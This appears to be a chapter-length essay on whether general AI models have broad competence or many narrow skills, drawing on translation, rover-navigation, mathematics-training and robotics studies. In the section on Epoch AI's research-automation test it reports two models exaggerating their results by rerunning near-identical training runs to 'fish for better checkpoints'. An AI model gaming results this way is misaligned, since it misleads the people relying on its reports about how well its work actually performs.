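On Earth, 900 megabytes is small enough for an ordinary phone. When Tencent compressed the model in roughly this way, it scored 69.0 on the WMT26 texts by the company's own measure, compared with 70.6 before compression and 66.5 for Microsoft Translator. Two of Google's small general models, Gemma4-E2B and Gemma4-E4B, scored 58.1 and 65.4 without reasoning. A dedicated model is therefore a good choice for a traveller with no internet connection or a lawyer who can't send a client's documents to another company. This advantage may not last, because compact general models are improving.

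Checking a translation is harder than checking a route. Engineers can simulate a drive before the rover moves, and AutoNav inspects the ground again on the way. Translations have no equivalent test, and people who need a translation often can't read one of the two languages. They may have to rely on another program, which can also make mistakes.

Kanojia and colleagues found that an early version of their selection program had chosen about 145 documents in the wrong language. Most were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The neural networks that scored the translations had rated some of these above correct ones. A much simpler program that only identifies languages caught them, although it also mistook some correct Indonesian for Malay. The final version used this program to penalise translations in the wrong language, and a separate check that the formatting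 was intact.

Narrow programs can therefore remain useful as checks on general models, even when those models do the main job better. For a Mars rover, Claude proposed a route, a simulator tested it and AutoNav drove it. This resembles the collection of bounded services that Drexler proposed, except that one of the services was a general model.

The checks have to cover the mistakes the general model is likely to make. If Claude had sent the rover towards a boulder, AutoNav would almost certainly have steered around it or stopped. Soft sand is more dangerous, because it doesn't show up on AutoNav's map. The planners' correction in December concerned this kind of ground.

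A more powerful computer on a future rover would remove some of the practical reasons for keeping AutoNav. But engineers can state exactly what AutoNav's safety check calculates and test it on slopes close to the limit. They can also test a general model on thousands of slopes, but they have no comparable rule for predicting how it will handle the next one.

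## How far competence carries over from one task to another

A general language model can translate a lease, write a computer program and plan a rover's route. It might have one broad competence, or many narrow ones that its developers trained into a single program. To find out which, researchers look for *transfer*, improvement at one task from training on another. They also look at how a model does on tasks absent from its training. A model with one broad competence should do fairly well on these, whereas one with many narrow competences should fail until its developers train it on them.

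Developers train leading models on much of the public internet, so it is hard to find a task that is absent from their training. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on the card game Earthborne Rangers partly because the game is obscure, so models are less likely to have been trained on it.

### AlphaZero's three separate players

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) starting with only the rules of each game. The strongest chess programs of the time judged positions by features that grandmasters had helped to choose, such as the king's safety. AlphaZero uses a neural network instead, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The program uses both to decide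 which sequences of moves to explore before it plays.

AlphaZero started by playing random games against itself. Training then moved the network's predictions of who would win towards the actual results, and its move probabilities towards the moves that looking ahead had favoured. The researchers used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against it. In shogi, it overtook the champion program in under two hours. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong.

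That description fits the method, but each game had its own network, which started from random play, so the chess network gained nothing from the games of shogi. A person who plays chess learns shogi more easily because both games involve trapping a king. The experiment did not test whether a network would too, so it is not evidence for or against transfer.

### Translating between untrained pairs

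Google's multilingual translation system is a better test because a single network handled several language pairs, while most neural translation systems in 2016 handled only one. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes networks trained on several pairs at once, with a marker at the start of each sentence to show which language to translate into. The researchers had one of these networks translate Portuguese into Spanish, although it had been trained only on Portuguese into English and English into Spanish.

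| System | Portuguese to Spanish, BLEU |
|---|---|
| Trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.6 |
| Trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.8 |
| Separate systems, translating through English | 30.9 |
| Trained directly on Portuguese to Spanish | 31.5 |
| Trained on both pairs in both directions, then briefly on Portuguese to Spanish | 31.8 |

The scores are dated, but they still show that skill at some language pairs can carry over to a new one. The network produced reasonable translations between Portuguese and Spanish, a pair it had not been trained on, though they were clearly worse than those of a system trained directly on that pair. If it had learned each pair as a separate skill, it should have been almost useless at this one. It then caught up using about a tenth as many Portuguese–Spanish examples as the directly trained system. Less carried over between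 unrelated languages. For Spanish to Japanese, another untrained pair, a larger network scored 9.1, about half the 18.0 that Google's systems achieved by translating through English.

The researchers also examined the numbers inside a network trained on English, Japanese and Korean. Sentences with the same meaning tended to have similar numbers, whatever the language. But in the Portuguese–Spanish network, many of the translations it hadn't been trained to make had numbers unlike those of the trained ones, and these translations tended to be worse. The network seems to have done best when it processed a new language pair like one it had been trained on.

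Sharing a network could also lower translation quality. A network for 12 language pairs, no bigger than the usual network for one, scored 5.6% lower on average than 12 separate networks. A larger version, with about a fifth of the separate networks' combined weights, scored 2.5% lower. When the researchers combined only pairs that translated into English, the shared network did slightly better than the separate ones. LeCun's group expects both effects, since tasks can share structure and still compete for capacity. All of these networks were trained only to translate, so the results can't show whether competence at translation would help with other tasks.

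### Practice hidden in the training text

Large language models later proved able to translate fairly well although nobody had deliberately trained them to do so. This apparent transfer from predicting text to translating it may be partly due to translations in their training text. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) checked the training text of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. They found over 30 million sentences alongside their translations, covering all 44 languages they looked for. Some had labels such as "French:" in front of them, the format that researchers were using to request translations.

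These passages were a tiny part of the training text, so they might have made no difference. To test this, the researchers trained smaller models with and without them, replacing the removed passages with other text. The table gives BLEU scores for translating into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the request.

| Training text | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
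|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No translations or other mixed-language text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Passages with translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half, so much of its apparent transfer was direct practice. The larger model lost less than two points, so most of its ability must have come from elsewhere. Even the version trained only on English scored 17.3, although some foreign text had probably slipped past the filters. This version could translate only from languages that use the Latin alphabet. Results from two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend, but they suggest that bigger models need less direct practice.

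Briakou and colleagues found that PaLM could translate better than earlier tests had shown. When they asked for translations out of English in the usual way, PaLM wrote in the correct language only 69% of the time. Writing the language's name in that language, such as "Français" instead of "French", raised this to 97%. The model could already write in the correct language, but the usual request often failed to make it do so.

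### Does mathematics help with anything else?

Developers train language models heavily in mathematics, partly because a program can easily check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 such models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere.

They then trained one general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone in two ways. In *imitation*, the model learned to copy a larger model's worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, it wrote its own solutions, and training made the ones with correct answers more likely. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

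| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. One reason may be that imitation changed the model's writing even when the request had nothing to do with mathematics. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the model's choice of 14 words or parts of words in its reply. Imitation had changed 158, and the additions included "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are better suited to working through a hard mathematics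 problem.

The very large gain in planning is less convincing than it looks, because the original model scored so low that it may often have failed to answer in the required form. Either kind of training could have corrected that problem.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the same mathematical training to a Qwen model and to Gemma, a model from Google. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model prefers. For example, suppose a model sets up equations half the time and searches through all the possibilities the other half. Equations usually work in mathematics, so training raises their share to 90%. If this preference carries over, the model will do better at other tasks that suit equations. At a task that only a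 search can solve, its success rate could fall from 50% to 10%, although it still knows how to search. Over ten tries, it would succeed at least once

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time.

Their measurements partly support this explanation. On 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. But about an eighth of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new, or just rare before training.

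Almost any training seems to improve a model's mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics test whichever of four subjects, including puzzles, it trained on. Its scores on puzzles and logic barely improved unless it trained on those subjects. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat raised a model's score on the same mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.2, compared with 79.8 after training on mathematics.

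The model probably learned the mathematics from its original training text, since chat is unlikely to have taught it much algebra. Further training then probably made it use that knowledge more often, as a better request did for PaLM. But *Where and What to Reward?* attributes the gains to better reasoning. The trained models also did better on competition problems when they had up to 32 tries, which is harder to explain if training only made them more consistent.

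Training on computer code is also thought to improve reasoning in general. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* by training models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens. They separated pure code from text that mixes code with explanations, and compared models trained with and without the pure code. Pure code made the models much better at programming but lowered their mathematics scores by about 14% overall. The researchers think earlier studies found broader benefits because they counted mixed text as code.

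The researchers kept the total amount of training text the same, so the models trained on pure code were trained on less of everything else. This may partly explain their lower scores, which don't necessarily mean that learning to program interferes with learning mathematics.

### Robots that learn from other robots

Transfer is harder for robots, because two robots may need different movements to pick up the same cup. In 2023 Google DeepMind and many university laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot in the Open X-Embodiment project. In one test, a Google robot attempted skills that it had never practised but another kind of robot had. A model trained without the pooled recordings succeeded in about 27% of attempts, and one trained with them in about 76%. When the researchers left out the recordings from the robot that had practised those skills, the success rate fell to about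 43%.

Recordings of other robots doing other things helped the Google robot somewhat, but the biggest gain came from recordings of a robot that had practised the skills being tested. This was still transfer, because the two robots had different bodies.

In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training. Over 97% of the examples in its first stage of training were of something else, such as other kinds of robot or pictures from the web. Leaving out the examples from other robots made the model worse at tidying. AutoNav can't benefit from other machines' experience in this way, since engineers wrote most of its procedures by hand. The engineers have to study what happened to earlier rovers and change the software themselves.

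### Easy questions and inconsistent answers

General models are also uneven, which is a reason to doubt that they have a single broad competence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that require the same skill but differ in their details.

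Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated the chance that a model answers a question correctly on a single try, and the chance that it gets all 16 answers right when it answers each question in a group of four questions four times.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
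| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five models average about 86% on the stricter score. Some drop is inevitable, because one wrong answer out of 16 is enough to fail. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a separate 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right only

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time.

It did much better than that because it made nearly all its mistakes on a few questions that it almost always got wrong, so its behaviour was quite consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed every time and the rest from questions it missed only sometimes.

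A model that couldn't count objects at all should fail all four questions in a counting group, but failing all four was unusual. When one of the top 12 models made any mistakes in a group, it usually made them on only one question. Different models often failed the same one, however. In one group about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question. That question produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced only 11. People had tried just one question from each group, so it isn't clear whether they would have found that question harder too.

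About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, usually by miscounting or misjudging a position or direction. This figure is approximate because a language model classified the mistakes, though a second model's classification gave 72%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test with 2,876 questions, also found that models were consistently weak at visual tasks that people find easy.

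Longer reasoning helped much more with some subjects than with others. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its score for getting all 16 answers right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about pictures. Better reasoning can't help much when the model has misread the picture. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model gave the standard answer to a familiar question, such as a well-known riddle, although the researchers had changed an important detail. These mistakes seem to result from too much training on the original question.

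People are uneven as well. The researchers' volunteers did best with pictures and worst with mathematics, rules and logic, whereas the models did best with mathematics and worst with pictures. We therefore can't conclude from unevenness alone that models lack general competence, unless we conclude the same about people. On the questions that the researchers kept, the volunteers were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. The comparison is rough because each person tried only one version of a question and nobody had to repeat an answer. But the selection should have favoured people, because the researchers chose questions that some earlier model got wrong and kept only those that at least three of four people got right.

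### Inventing a training method

The exam's questions are easy, but they come from familiar areas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of something much newer to the models. Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a way of training language models that would match a recent human method they had not seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

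GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would look like progress. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Two newer models probably had the human method in their training text. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several experiments gave poor results. Neither matched the original, so even with the right idea, the models had trouble carrying it out.

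This is good evidence that models able to write excellent code can still be poor at research that depends on code. But no humans took the same test. The researchers chose the human method because it had worked, and most people given the same equipment would probably have failed to invent anything as good. The models' failure also doesn't mean they can't discover anything. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress, formally verified by computer, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics gives a model clearer feedback than training experiments do, because a proof checker can test whether each step is correct, whereas the results of a training run may improve by luck.

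Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. These tasks are a wide range for one program, but few employers would accept a third of the work being wrong or missing.

### Three kinds of limit

People may say an AI system "can't do" a task when it can't attempt it at all, does it unreliably, or needs a great deal of practice first. The table gives an example of each for three systems.

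| System | Can't attempt | Does unreliably | Does only after much practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation engine | Advising the tenant about her lease | Choosing pronouns that depend on an earlier sentence | Translating a new language well |
| Perseverance's driving software | Deciding whether a rock is worth drilling | Tracking its movement over smooth ground | Nothing, because engineers have to change it |
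| General language model | Lifting a box without a robot | Counting partly hidden objects in a picture | Solving competition mathematics problems |

When a system can't attempt a task, the reason is usually that it can't produce the right kind of output. A general model is less limited in this way because it can produce words, code and commands, which are enough for many tasks, including planning a rover's drive.

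Unreliability matters most when nobody checks the result. The rover can stop when it loses track of its movement, but a general model that miscounts the mugs may give its answer with complete confidence. Asking again will reveal a mistake that the model makes only occasionally, but it won't help with the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always gets wrong.

Chollet defines intelligence mainly by how efficiently a system learns, and the need for practice limits that efficiency. A high score doesn't show how much practice a system needed. Google's translation network needed relatively few examples to become good at translating Portuguese into Spanish, which suggests that it already had most of the necessary skill.

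A low score can also be misleading. PaLM's habit of answering in the wrong language could have been mistaken for an inability to translate until researchers changed the request. The models in Epoch AI's test could attempt the research and had plenty of equipment, but they didn't succeed. One test can't show whether more practice would have helped.

### Two readings of the same results

The view that a general model is a bundle of narrow skills can explain most of these results. On this view, a model seems general mainly because its training text contains practice at almost everything. PaLM's training data included millions of translations, the robots did best when another robot had practised the same skills, and training in mathematics often failed to help with other tasks. A person who can reason through a competition problem can also count mugs, but a model is much more likely to have one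 of these abilities without the other.

Someone who thinks generality comes in degrees can point out that a bundle of separate skills should show no transfer, yet these studies found a good deal. A network translated between languages it had never practised together, and recordings of unrelated robots still helped. The larger model in Briakou's experiment kept most of its ability to translate after losing its practice material. GPT-6.2's perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to explain by practice at those games. People, too, learn most skills through practice and are better at some than others, so on this view general competence doesn't have to be even.

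The evidence shows that models do more than repeat what they have practised, but practice at one task doesn't reliably improve the others. It is still unclear how much of a leading model's breadth comes from practice, because its training text contains examples of so many tasks. The most direct test would be to repeat Briakou's experiment on a much larger scale, removing everything related to one task and retraining the model from scratch. That would be extremely expensive, and researchers would have to find every relevant example among trillions of words.
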